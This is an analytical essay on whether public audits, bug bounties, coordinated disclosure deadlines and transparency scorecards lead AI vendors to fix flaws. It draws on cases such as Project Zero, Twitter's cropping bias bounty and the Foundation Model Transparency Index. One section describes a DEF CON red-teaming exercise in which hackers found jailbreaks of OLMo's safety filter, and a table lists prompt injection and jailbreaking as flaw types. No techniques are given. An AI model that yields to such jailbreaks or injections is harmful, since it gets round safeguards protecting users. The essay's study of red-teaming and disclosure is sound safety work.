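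In the researchers' defense, Tech Policy Press' *Facebook is eager to be the arbiter of truth about itself* argued that the people who had not consented were advertisers, whose ads were already public. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and had reviewed the extension's handling of privacy, called Facebook's justification wrong (Vincent, 2021, *Facebook's ban of third-party researchers 'deeply concerning'*). Flux (2021) reported that Laura Edelson, one of the researchers, said Facebook disabled the accounts hours after the team told the company it was studying disinformation about the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Facebook had already been threatening action for ten months, so that message cannot have started the dispute, though it may have affected the timing.

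The data the company offered could not fully replace Ad Observer, which recorded what people saw. Researchers cannot easily check what a company has left out of a dataset it prepared.

In July 2023, X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that had published reports on hate speech and disinformation that X left on its platform. X accused the group of a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers, but based its legal argument on a contract. CCDH had opened an account in 2019 and so accepted terms that banned scraping, the automated copying of data from a website. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the terms did not define the word.

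Judge Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that X wanted damages for harm to its reputation without having to plead defamation (Courthouse News, *Judge dumps X data scraping suit against hate speech monitor*). X appealed, arguing that this was an ordinary contract claim for economic losses (MLex, *X Corp. moves to revive data-scraping case*, 2024). At an appeals hearing, one judge questioned the claim for damages and another doubted that anyone could be liable for publishing true information (Law360, *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*). The appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet.

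Winning a lawsuit can still be expensive. Media Matters, another watchdog that X has sued, said it had spent millions of dollars on its defense. In December 2025 the same appeals court lifted an order that had stopped X from pursuing its lawsuits against Media Matters in Ireland and Singapore, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025). A university researcher with no legal budget might reasonably choose to study something else. Nobody has counted how many have made that choice, so it is hard to say whether the benefits of published audits outweigh the public access lost because of them.

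### What independence would fix

Defenders of external audits reply that these faults belong to audits the vendor controls. This is a good answer in the case of HireVue, which chose the auditor, agreed on the scope and wrote the press release. It is even better for the old system in Gujarat, because the same audit firms became more honest once the plants stopped choosing and paying them.

Auditor independence only partly addresses the concern raised by Manheim and colleagues, because an independent auditor can also use an outdated test, and a good score on it would mislead customers just as badly.

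The reply does not help the NYU researchers or CCDH. Facebook and X did not control those audits, so Facebook banned the researchers' accounts and X sued CCDH. Some researchers want vendors to promise a safe harbor, under which they would not sue or ban people who test their systems in good faith. Without one, outsiders who want to avoid bans and lawsuits may have to accept the data the vendor offers, which again gives the vendor a say in what they can find.

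## The case for reporting flaws to the vendor first, with bounties and deadlines

In computer security, someone who finds a flaw in a company's software can often report it to a dedicated address, with a promise that the company will not sue and sometimes a payment. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) note in *To Err is AI* that this relationship between outsiders and vendors took decades to build, and they would like AI to avoid the years of hostility that security went through.

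People from this field usually favor a private report, followed by publication at a set deadline. The private report gives engineers a head start on anyone who would exploit the flaw, and the deadline stops the vendor from ignoring it. Gender Shades partly followed this approach, which is called coordinated disclosure, although some researchers use that term for an older practice in which the vendor decides when to publish.

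### How a deadline works

A researcher finds a flaw, works out how to reproduce it and sends the vendor a report. The vendor's engineers confirm the flaw and judge how serious it is, then write a fix, called a patch, and release it to users. Finally, the researcher publishes the details. If the vendor runs a bug bounty, it pays for reports it accepts as valid.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws in Google's and other companies' products, sets the best-known deadline. Under its rules (Google Project Zero, 2019, since updated), a vendor has 90 days to release a patch. If it releases one on day 60, the team publishes the details 30 days later. A vendor can get a 14-day extension if it commits to releasing a patch by day 104. Otherwise the team publishes the details on day 90, even if users have no patch.

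A vendor can also reply that the reported behavior is not a flaw, or that it will not be fixed. Project Zero then publishes the report with its own assessment of the vendor's answer. This makes it risky for vendors to reject a report just to be rid of it, and the team says they have become much better at assessing its reports as a result.

### What disclosure and deadlines did for software

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, measured how publication affects patching. They combined records from SecurityFocus, a security information service, with records from CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports to vendors and publishes them. Their statistical model estimates a hazard:

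hazard = chance that a vendor releases a patch at a given moment, if it has not already done so

Disclosure made vendors nearly two and a half times as likely to patch an unpatched flaw on any given day. If that daily chance were 1% without disclosure, half of the flaws would remain after about 69 days. Raising it to 2.5% would shorten that time to about 27 days.

This study offers better evidence than most audits of AI can, because it compares many flaws before and after disclosure. But the disclosures were not random. Flaws that attackers are already using may be more likely to become public, and vendors would hurry to fix those anyway. The study also found that vendors were slower to fix flaws that CERT had not disclosed, so it may matter who publishes.

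The study measures what vendors do after publication, while a deadline is meant to make them act before it. The main evidence on whether deadlines do this is Project Zero's own record. Google's researchers had let vendors set the timing for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Project Zero started in 2014 with a deadline, and the table shows how vendors responded.

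| Period | Bugs counted | Fixed within 90 days | Fixed within 90 days or the grace period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to February 2015 | 154 | 85% | no grace period yet |
| 2019 to 2021 | 346 | 85% | 95% |
| February 2015 to July 2025 | 1,927 | 85% | 97% |

The first row comes from Google (2015), the second from Schoen (2022) and the third from Google Project Zero. Vendors have met the 90-day limit at about the same rate throughout, and the higher figures people usually quote include the grace period. Google also reported that vendors met the limit for 95% of the 73 bugs that the team had filed and vendors had fixed since 1 October 2014. That figure was bound to look good because it came out in February 2015, when a bug filed in December could be counted only if the vendor had fixed it quickly.

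The average time vendors took to fix a flaw fell from 67 days in 2019 to 52 days in 2021, according to Schoen, who warns that the team may have picked different products to examine. Over the three years, Linux developers averaged 25 days and Microsoft averaged 83, partly because it releases most security updates once a month.

The rates leave out bugs that vendors refused to fix, but those were only 14 of the 376 reported from 2019 to 2021. The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. Every bug had a deadline, so the only comparison is with how slowly vendors worked before 2014, and software companies may have been getting better at security anyway. Project Zero is also an unusual reporter. Vendors know that it is usually right and that it will publish, and Schoen accepts that they may treat its reports as a special case. Some vendors have put its reports ahead of others that had no deadline,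 so part of the gain may have come from making other researchers' reports wait longer.

Deadlines also carry a risk, since Project Zero sometimes publishes a flaw before users can protect themselves against it. It had done so 95 times by July 2025. The team argues that this makes little difference to attackers, who usually need several flaws and a lot of skilled work to turn one of its reports into an attack.

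Since July 2025 Google Project Zero has also announced each report within about a week, without the technical details, so the vendor faces some publicity from the start. Willis (2025) explains that one company's patch often has to pass through another company's product before it reaches anyone's phone, and the second company may not know one is coming. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists the vendor, product and deadline for each report. In November 2026 it listed several reports sent to Apple on 30 October, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

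### When there is nothing to patch

A software patch usually changes a few lines of code, and the researcher can check that the flaw is gone. No line of code makes a language model invent a quotation or describe Muslims as violent. The vendor can retrain the model or add a filter, but either may only make the behavior rarer. A 90-day deadline works less well when nobody can tell on day 90 whether the vendor has fixed the flaw.

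Vendors also disagree with researchers about what counts as a flaw. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws, 40% ran a bug bounty and only 18% mentioned AI flaws. The table shows how often that 18% accepted or excluded some common types of AI flaw.

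| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the vendor's model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack the model) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (made-up content) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but vendors show a clear pattern of accepting flaws that resemble ordinary security breaches or threaten their own property, and often excluding flaws in the model's answers. Some vendors' policies call such answers expected behavior, and others exclude them on the grounds that they have no measurable effect on security. Meta's policy excludes problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced", and OpenAI's excludes some that "cannot be fixed directly".

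Vendors have reasonable grounds for excluding hallucinations from bug bounties, since every language model sometimes makes things up and a company that paid for each example would soon run out of money. But Piao and colleagues also found that most publicly reported AI incidents concern content, which these policies tend to exclude. If the BBC had reported AI assistants' inaccurate answers through a bug bounty instead of publishing them, most of the policies that mention hallucination would have excluded its report.

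Private reports of more technical flaws can fail too. Piao and colleagues describe a research team that told several vendors about a weakness in their commercial language software. The team got little response, and most of the vendors did not fix the weakness at the time.

### Twitter's photo cropping

Twitter is the usual example of a company that applied the security approach to bias. Its cropping algorithm, which dates from 2018, favored white faces. Twitter had trained it on eye-tracking data, and it centered each crop on the point it predicted people would look at first.

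On 18 September 2020, Colin Madland, a PhD student, noticed that Twitter's preview of a picture of him and a Black colleague always showed Madland, who is white. He posted about it, and other users began running their own tests. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023) describes a popular test in which users put Barack Obama and the white senator Mitch McConnell far apart in one tall image. The preview seemed to show McConnell wherever they placed him.

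Twitter replied on 1 October 2020 in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come*. The company said that its tests before launch had not shown racial or gender bias, apologized for not publishing them and promised to rely less on automatic cropping. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021), Shen, DeVos and colleagues think the tests missed the problem because people used the product in ways the team had not expected. The tests were also small. Twitter had compared 200 pairs of faces for each pair of groups, and in a sample that size, chance alone can easily move the result seven percentage points away from an even split.

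Twitter's larger study, reported in *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), found a 4% difference from an even split in favor of white people over Black people, small enough for the first tests to have missed. The difference was 7% among women and 2% among men. The McConnell pictures had therefore pointed to a real bias but made it look much stronger than it was. Users had posted cases in which the algorithm favored men, but the study found that it favored women by 8% on average.

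Twitter concluded that people should decide how to crop their own pictures, rather than retraining the algorithm. It began testing uncropped photos in its phone apps in March 2021 and had released them to everyone by 19 May. Li and colleagues write that Twitter removed the algorithm altogether, but by Twitter's own account the change applied only to photos of standard proportions.

On 30 July 2021, more than two months after releasing uncropped photos, Twitter opened a bias bounty, sharing the algorithm's code and inviting anyone to look for further harms. Rumman Chowdhury, who led its machine-learning ethics team, ran the contest with Jutta Williams, a product lead on the team. They announced the winners on 8 August and awarded $7,000, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021).

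The entrants found problems that Twitter's study had not looked for. The winning entry showed that the algorithm favored slim, young faces with light or warm skin, as Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* recounts. Other entrants found that it disfavored people with white or grey hair and favored English over Arabic script. These were good results for a contest that lasted about a week and cost less than many companies spend on a consultant.

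But the bounty did not cause the repair. The Next Web's *Twitter's image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021) noted that Twitter had already dropped the algorithm. The users whose tests led to that decision had posted their results publicly, without private notice or a deadline, so the case is better evidence for embarrassing a vendor than for telling it first. Twitter took about eight months to respond fully, much longer than the 90 days Project Zero allows, although it had to design a replacement as well as switch off the algorithm.

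In *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, Kayser-Bril thought the contest mostly revealed how powerless regulators were. Twitter had chosen which algorithm to open, written the rules and picked the judges, and nobody could make it do the same for a more important system. Nobody could make it continue either, and it broke up Chowdhury's team in the layoffs of November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company.

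### Two days of flaw reports at DEF CON

In August 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, let hackers at the DEF CON conference in Las Vegas test its language model OLMo for flaws. Over two days, 495 people filed 200 reports, and the organizers paid $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. McGregor and colleagues, who helped run the exercise, wanted to see whether the methods of security reporting would work for a system whose failures are partly random.

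The institute first published a description of what OLMo and its safety filter were supposed to do, and a flaw was any behavior that fell outside that description. A panel from the institute and UL Research Institutes, a safety research organization, assessed whether each problem was significant, supported by the evidence and inconsistent with the description. This avoids much of the argument over what behavior is expected, because the vendor has to say so in advance.

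The panel sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because the hacker had shown only a single failure of a known kind. Suppose a vendor says its filter stops 95% of harmful requests. One request that gets through doesn't contradict the vendor's description, which already allows for 5% getting through, but 30 out of 100 would show that it is wrong. Many of the hackers were used to security work, where one successful break-in is enough, and had to learn to collect evidence like scientists.

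During the event, the panel began paying $50 for interesting single failures to keep people engaged, and kept $500 for systematic ones. Hackers then produced so many single jailbreaks that the panel stopped paying for them at the end of the first day. One security engineer complained about both decisions but went on to demonstrate systematic failures, and he left with $2,350.

During the event, the institute mainly changed how it described the model. A policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong, and the institute added a statement that the model was not meant for this. McGregor and colleagues believe this substantially reduces the risk for responsible users. That seems optimistic, because few people read a model's documentation before asking it a legal question, and the model would answer them as before. The hackers also found jailbreaks that the institute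 had not known about, and the institute expected to use the reports in the next versions of the model and the filter. While processing the reports, the panel discovered that the filter had a more permissive setting than it had expected.

The exercise shows that outsiders and a vendor can agree on what counts as a flaw and get through 200 reports in a weekend. But the institute was an unusually willing vendor. It had invited the hackers, made deliberately unachievable claims for them to disprove, and put staff in the room to help them improve their reports.

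### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accept

The large AI companies are more open to reports than most vendors. Piao and colleagues count Google and Anthropic, though not OpenAI, among nine "active supporters" that explain clearly which AI flaws they want to hear about. Anthropic's policy invites reports on any safety concern with its Claude models. Google's security program accepts three of four types of prompt attack and sends complaints about content elsewhere. Google says it excludes jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and preventing them completely may be impossible.

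Piao and colleagues found 33 bounty programs across the industry with published rewards for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same as for traditional security flaws, nine paid more than for most flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None offered more for an AI flaw than for the most severe traditional flaw.

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, including four at these companies.

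| Reporting system | What it covers | Required fields | Allows public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on the HackerOne platform | Security vulnerabilities | 5 | Yes |
| Google, AI vulnerability program | Security vulnerabilities | 8–9 | Yes |
| OpenAI, on the Bugcrowd platform | Security vulnerabilities | 4 | Yes |
| OpenAI, form for reporting content | Safety incidents | 6–9 | No |

Someone who reports a security hole to OpenAI can expect to publish it eventually, but the form for reporting harmful content offers no route to publication. Even where the rules allow publication, Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers make reports public or share them with competitors whose models may have the same flaw. This makes it hard for an outsider to calculate a fix rate for any of the three companies and compare it with Project Zero's. The companies' policies describe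 which reports they will accept and pay for, but not which flaws they fix.

The deadline, which Project Zero considers essential, is mostly missing too. Companies and coordinators told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether a researcher has published a flaw or is about to, because it helps them decide what to fix first. Only Google's program and CERT ask about this on their forms. An AI bounty without a publication date resembles the system that Google's researchers gave up on in 2014, except that the reporter may be paid.

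Reporting is also tiring, because some flaws affect many companies' models and a researcher who finds one has to fill in a different form for each company. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), an earlier paper from some of the same researchers, called for standard reports, disclosure programs that cover all kinds of flaws and a shared system for passing reports on. FLARE-AI is an attempt to build this. Its single form has six required fields, and it can send the completed report to dozens of developers, agencies and databases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design. The form should save researchers time, but it places companies under no new obligation to act on reports.

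### Protection for the people who test

The 2025 paper also asked vendors to offer researchers a safe harbor. Piao and colleagues found that 67% of disclosure policies that mention AI include some form of safe harbor, compared with 18% of the rest. But only 48 of the 264 vendors have policies that mention AI. Counting vendors with no policy, roughly one in five offers any form of safe harbor.

A bug bounty's safe harbor usually protects people who follow the bounty's rules, which are about security. Someone who creates hundreds of accounts to test a chatbot for bias may be breaking the terms of service to look for something the bounty does not cover. McGregor and colleagues therefore want protection for independent testing of language models even where the vendor has no reporting program.

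A vendor's promise not to sue or ban a researcher doesn't protect the researcher from criminal prosecution. Image generators can produce child sexual abuse material, for example, and a researcher who keeps the output as evidence may be committing a crime. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems warn people about this. Their own form asks about such material at the start and directs the reporter to the proper authorities instead of accepting the evidence.

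## Would vendors have improved without the audits?

It is unclear how much of the improvement in face analysis was due to the audit, because nobody tested the vendors it didn't name at the start. Scorecards that cover the same companies every year look more promising, since they at least record where each company started.

### Three editions of a transparency index

Researchers at Stanford and several other universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index. It scores companies on how much they tell the public about their main foundation model, a large AI model that many products are built on. The researchers check 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company discloses what it pays the people who label its training data, and each yes earns a point. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025.

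The researchers collected their information differently in 2024, and in 2025 they also replaced most of the indicators. These changes make it hard to tell whether publication worked for a few months and then stopped working.

Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues compiled the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index by searching the internet for what ten companies had published. For the second edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (2024), they kept the same indicators but asked companies to submit reports, and 14 of the 19 they contacted did. The reports could include facts that a company had never made public, and every company added some, for an average of 16.6 indicators. These new disclosures accounted for 14.2 points, about two thirds, of the 21-point rise in the average score. The rest probably came from the different mix of companies, facts the first search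 had missed, and whatever the companies had published on their own in the meantime.

The new disclosures are better evidence of cause and effect than a falling error rate. Writer, a startup that sells language models to businesses, revealed in its report that building its model produced about 207 tonnes of carbon emissions. Writer would probably not have published that figure in the spring of 2024 if nobody had asked. But the first edition had not covered Writer, so the company was not reacting to a bad score, though it may have wanted to avoid one.

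Bommasani and colleagues also borrowed an idea from the Gender Shades re-audit and compared the eight companies they had scored before with the six newcomers. The eight had gained 19 points on average, yet they finished only one point ahead of the newcomers. Most of the improvement probably came from the request for a report, which both groups received. If embarrassment over the 2023 scores had caused it, the newcomers should have lagged behind. The newcomers had also had months to read the indicators, and all of them had volunteered. Two of the original ten companies, Cohere and Inflection, declined to take part again.

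Some of the points took little effort to earn. The average score on data labor, which covers the people who create or label training data, rose from 17% to 50%, largely because several companies stated that they used no outside workers. Without those companies, the new average was 36%. The gains also varied widely by company. AI21 Labs gained 50 points and OpenAI gained one, although each resubmitted its model from the year before.

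### What changed in 2025

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) made many of the indicators stricter. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in terms as broad as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model for. The last row of the table gives the average for the six companies that appear in every edition: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

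| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who compiled the information | Researchers | Companies | Companies for 7, researchers for 6 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |
| Average, all companies | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Average, the same six companies | 36 | 54 | 43 |

Much of the 17-point fall in the overall average came from changes in which companies the index covered. The average for the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell only 6 points, from 55 to 49. The four newcomers in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, and the highest scorer of 2024, a group led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, was no longer in the index.

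The newcomers' low scores resemble the Gender Shades result, in which vendors that hadn't been named before did much worse. But the index's 2024 newcomers did about as well as the other companies. The two years probably differ because all the 2024 newcomers had agreed to write reports, while none of the 2025 newcomers had. Companies that agree to take part tend to be more open to begin with, so a comparison of newcomers and returning companies can favor either group, depending on who volunteers.

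Stricter indicators could explain a 6-point fall, but not why some companies' scores rose so much while others' fell so far. IBM went from 64 to 95, the highest score in the index's history, and Writer from 56 to 72. Mistral fell from 55 to 18, and Meta from 60 to 31.

Mistral's fall is hard to interpret because in 2024 it wrote its own report about a model anyone could download, while in 2025 the researchers compiled the report and the model was closed. Reports compiled by the researchers scored about half as much as those written by companies, mainly because a company can reveal facts that an outsider cannot find. That difference does not explain Meta's fall, since Meta wrote its own report in both years. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta did not publish a technical report for Llama 4. OpenAI, which fell from 49 to 35, named Microsoft Azure as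 its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025.

The ranking of the six long-standing companies also changed. Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to last and second to last in 2025, while AI21 Labs rose from fifth to first and Anthropic from fourth to second. Companies that wanted to protect their reputation for openness had two years to respond to the published scores, but neither Meta nor OpenAI seems to have done so.

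The index clearly had some influence at IBM. Nearly all of IBM's answers followed the format of the examples the researchers sent with the 2025 indicators. Wan and colleagues also sent every company its draft scores privately before publication, and the average rose by almost 10 points during the exchanges that followed. Part of the rise came from correcting mistakes, but some companies also disclosed more. As with the 2024 reports, the change came from direct contact with companies that knew a public score was coming.

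That influence depends on companies taking part. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company told the researchers that its team was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer.

The index's website still lists the 2025 edition as the latest. The next edition will be harder to interpret, because the European Union now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and penalties under its AI Act began to apply in August 2026. Wan and colleagues expect the law to raise scores. If it does, readers who look only at the averages could credit the index for improvements that the law caused.

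Researchers can also ask people inside the companies. Bommasani and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Kogen of a similar scorecard, the Ranking Digital Rights Index, which rated the privacy and free-expression policies of 26 technology companies in 2018. Kogen read the scorecard's internal documents, interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the scorecard had clearly influenced the companies. Interviews can reveal that an employee used a bad score to win an argument with a manager, but they are weaker evidence of what the company would have done without the score, because the people interviewed don't know that either.

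### The BBC's second round

Better models could explain why the share of AI assistants' answers with significant issues fell from 51% in the BBC's first round to 37% in its second. To answer a question about the news, an assistant has to search for articles, identify the most recent one and summarize it without adding anything. Vendors train each new model to do these things better for programmers, lawyers and other users who give it documents to read, and this also improves its answers about the news.

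An auditor could check whether the assistants would have improved without the audits by testing them on documents unrelated to news, such as company accounts. The error rate the BBC measured fell by about a quarter. If errors on company accounts fell by a quarter over the same months, better models would be a more likely cause than the audits. Some vendors also keep old models available to developers for a while, so an auditor could give the old and new versions the same questions and articles and see how much of the gain comes from the model alone.

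The second round allows a rough comparison. The first audit covered only answers about the BBC's journalism, so if vendors had responded by fixing how their assistants handle BBC articles, the assistants should have answered the BBC's questions better than the other broadcasters' questions. They did, with significant issues in 37% of answers to the BBC's questions, compared with 45% in the study as a whole. But the BBC's questions were in English, which language models tend to handle best, and each broadcaster's own journalists judged the answers. Nobody had tested the assistants on the other broadcasters' news a few months earlier, so this comparison lacks a baseline too.

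More frequent tests would help even without a comparison group. Suppose an assistant gets 60%, 57% and 54% of its answers wrong in the three months before an audit, and 51%, 48% and 45% in the three months after. The average falls from 57% to 48%, but the error rate falls by three points a month throughout, so there is no sign that the audit contributed anything. A single test before publication and another after could not reveal this trend.

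In July 2026, after two rounds of publicity, the EBU went further and called for enforceable accountability from AI companies for the accuracy of AI-generated news, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). It was still using the 2025 results, citing the 45% figure and the same study's finding that 31% of answers had problems with their sources.

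Newer tests of chatbots have had mixed results. In August 2026 NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked chatbots and search engines about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*). The same week Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that several models had repeated misinformation about faked images, wars and the royal family. A single round of either test cannot show whether vendors are responding to auditors.

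Full Fact found that models repeated false claims both before and after it published articles correcting them. This is evidence against the idea that an assistant will fix itself once the right answer is online. It is weaker evidence about the effect of naming vendors, because the articles were about the false claims and not the companies whose chatbots repeated them.

Full Fact has also started a recurring benchmark, which could supply the repeated measurements that the BBC's study lacks. The title of its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, suggests that a chatbot's answers can change overnight. If so, an auditor has to ask each question on several days to avoid mistaking ordinary variation for a fix.

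### Environmental ratings with a comparison group

Researchers who study pollution have records that AI auditors lack. Large industrial plants in the United States must report their toxic emissions to the government every year, whether or not anyone rates the companies that own them, so researchers have a baseline even for unrated companies.

Chatterji and Toffel's *How firms respond to being rated* (2010) studied environmental ratings that help investors choose "socially responsible" companies and avoid the others. A major rating agency had decided to cover more companies, which gave them a natural experiment with more than 650 US firms, described in an earlier draft, *Shamed and Able* (2007). They predicted that firms with poor ratings would improve the most, especially where improvement was cheap, and the evidence supported this. Chicago Booth's *One Way to Tame Polluters* likewise reports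 that firms with poor environmental ratings tend to cut their toxic emissions more than firms with good ratings or none.

The design is better than anything available for AI products because the agency widened its coverage for its own reasons, regardless of whether the newly rated firms were about to install cleaner equipment. In AI, journalists often test a product just after launch, when the vendor is about to fix many things anyway.

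But the agency did not choose firms at random, so the ones it added may have differed from the ones it left out. Some firms with poor ratings may also have improved only because a more normal year followed a bad one, so the fairest comparison is with unrated firms whose records were just as bad.

Unrated firms may not be a clean comparison group either. Sharkey and Bromley (2015) studied KLD, which rated companies for socially responsible investors. They compared how many pounds of toxic chemicals firms released each year, using firms that KLD began rating between 2001 and 2004 and firms that stayed unrated. In heavily regulated industries, the unrated firms also changed their behavior as more of their peers received ratings, perhaps because managers expected to be rated too. AI vendors not named in an audit might react the same way.

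Good ratings may have the opposite effect. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes a study of some of KLD's first ratings, from the early 1990s, which found that firms with favorable ratings went on to perform worse. A scorecard could therefore lead the worst companies to improve and the best ones to make less effort.

The transparency index shows a similar pattern. Of the six long-standing companies, AI21 Labs and Amazon had the lowest scores in 2023 and gained the most by 2025, 41 and 27 points respectively. Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores and lost 23 and 13 points. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest AI companies want to avoid a particularly low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. But with only six companies, chance and business decisions could easily produce the same pattern. Meta, for example,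 had its own reasons to publish less about Llama 4, regardless of its 2023 score.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Auditors could borrow from the Gujarat pollution experiment and draw lots to decide which vendors to name first. They would first test every vendor privately to get a baseline for each. Then they would publish the results for a random half, wait six months, and test all the vendors again before naming the rest.

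The auditors would also keep half of their questions secret to see whether any fixes worked beyond the published cases. The table shows invented results for such an experiment.

| Fall in error rate after six months | Published questions | Secret questions |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors named first | 20 points | 9 points |
| Vendors not yet named | 6 points | 5 points |
| Estimated effect of naming | 14 points | 4 points |

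Naming added 14 points on the published questions but only 4 on the secret ones, so most of its effect did not carry over to similar cases.

The main obstacle to testing this is that there are few large AI vendors. The BBC tested four assistants. If it had named only two, chosen at random, there would have been six possible pairs, so the named pair would have had a 1 in 6 chance of being the two that improved most even if naming had no effect. With eight vendors and four named, that chance drops to 1 in 70, so seeing the four named vendors improve most would be fairly convincing evidence that naming had an effect.

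Auditors can work around the small number of vendors by randomizing faults instead. Suppose they find 200 separate faults in several assistants and publish a random 100. A year later, the vendors have fixed 70 of the published faults and 45 of the unpublished ones. A better model would help with both halves equally, so the extra 25 repairs are probably due to publication. But if publication led a vendor to find and remove an underlying cause, the unpublished faults would disappear too, and the comparison would miss the audit's best result. Randomizing vendors as well would cover most of this gap.

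Both designs are uncomfortable for auditors. A newspaper that has found a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice will not want to hold the story for six months because of a lottery. The auditors could protect users better by warning all the vendors privately at the start, but the experiment would then measure how much publicity adds to a private report, not the effect of an audit compared with no audit. That would still be useful to know, because it is one of the main points on which people from computer security and advocates of public naming disagree. If a fault is seriously dangerous, though, the auditors should probably leave it out of the experiment and publish it.

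### How much credit the audits can take for now

Until someone runs such an experiment, the kind of change a vendor makes matters more than its size in judging whether an audit caused it. Fewer mistakes in news answers are weak evidence of an audit's effect, because vendors were working on accuracy anyway. A carbon figure that first appears in a report to the transparency index is strong evidence, because the company had no obvious product reason to release it. Meta's Variance Reduction System is also strong evidence, because it raised advertisers' costs and Meta had no obvious product reason to build it.

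The pollution studies make it plausible that some companies respond to a bad public score, but they cannot show how large the response would be at an AI company, where fixing a problem may mean retraining a model rather than fitting a filter to a chimney. No research published so far supports a general estimate of how much naming an AI vendor reduces its errors.

Even the well-documented gains may not last. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed, for the transparency index, the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions involved in building its model. A year later it disclosed none of these figures, though it had the highest score of the six long-standing companies.

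## What set apart the audits that led to repairs

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study comparing cases where someone acted on the criticism with cases where nobody did. It examined campaigns against 40 algorithms that critics considered harmful. In 24 cases, at least one organization had stopped using the algorithm or dropped plans to use it. The other 16 algorithms were still in use.

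### Forty campaigns against algorithms

Johnson and colleagues started with cases they knew from earlier research. They then read every report in three databases of AI incidents, consulted campaigners and academics, and searched for cases outside the United States and Europe. They chose 40 cases that covered many fields, from chatbots to policing, and had enough public documents to reconstruct what happened. They built a timeline for each and looked for differences between algorithms that were abandoned within days and those that lasted for years. Many of the organizations they studied were public agencies that had bought or commissioned an algorithm, so the results cover customers as well as vendors.

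The campaigns tended to go through six phases:

1. Discovery: the public learns that the algorithm exists or that it does harm.
2. Diagnosis: critics gather evidence by testing the algorithm or requesting documents about its design.
3. Dissemination: critics take their evidence to the press, social media or the street.
4. Dialogue: the organization denies, ignores or accepts the criticism.
5. Decision: the organization, or an authority above it, repairs the algorithm, keeps it or ends its use.
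6. Death: the organization winds the algorithm down and, occasionally, compensates people.

Some campaigns skipped phases or went back to earlier ones, and their speed varied widely. In May 2023 an activist posted screenshots of Tessa, a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, giving advice that could trigger an eating disorder. A vice president of the association accused her of lying, then retracted the accusation. Two days after the post, the association announced that it would shut Tessa down. Change came more slowly in Jordan, where the government has used an algorithm since 2019 to help decide which poor families receive cash. After complaints, the government stopped using the algorithm to set benefit amounts but kept using it to decide eligibility. Human Rights Watch published a critical investigation in June 2023, and the algorithm was still in use when Johnson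 and colleagues wrote.

One reason for the difference is that people talking to a chatbot know it is there and can show others its replies. A family rejected by an algorithm may not know the algorithm exists, and the Jordanian government refuses to reveal which indicators of poverty it uses. A chatbot is also easy to switch off, whereas officials had to quickly find another way to assess people when US courts struck down algorithms that allocated home care.

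Johnson and colleagues also found that visible criticism brought quicker responses. Oregon's human services department had spent four years piloting a tool that predicted child maltreatment, and it decided to stop two weeks after an Associated Press story. But a US senator had contacted the department right after the story, so it is hard to say whether the publicity or the senator mattered more.

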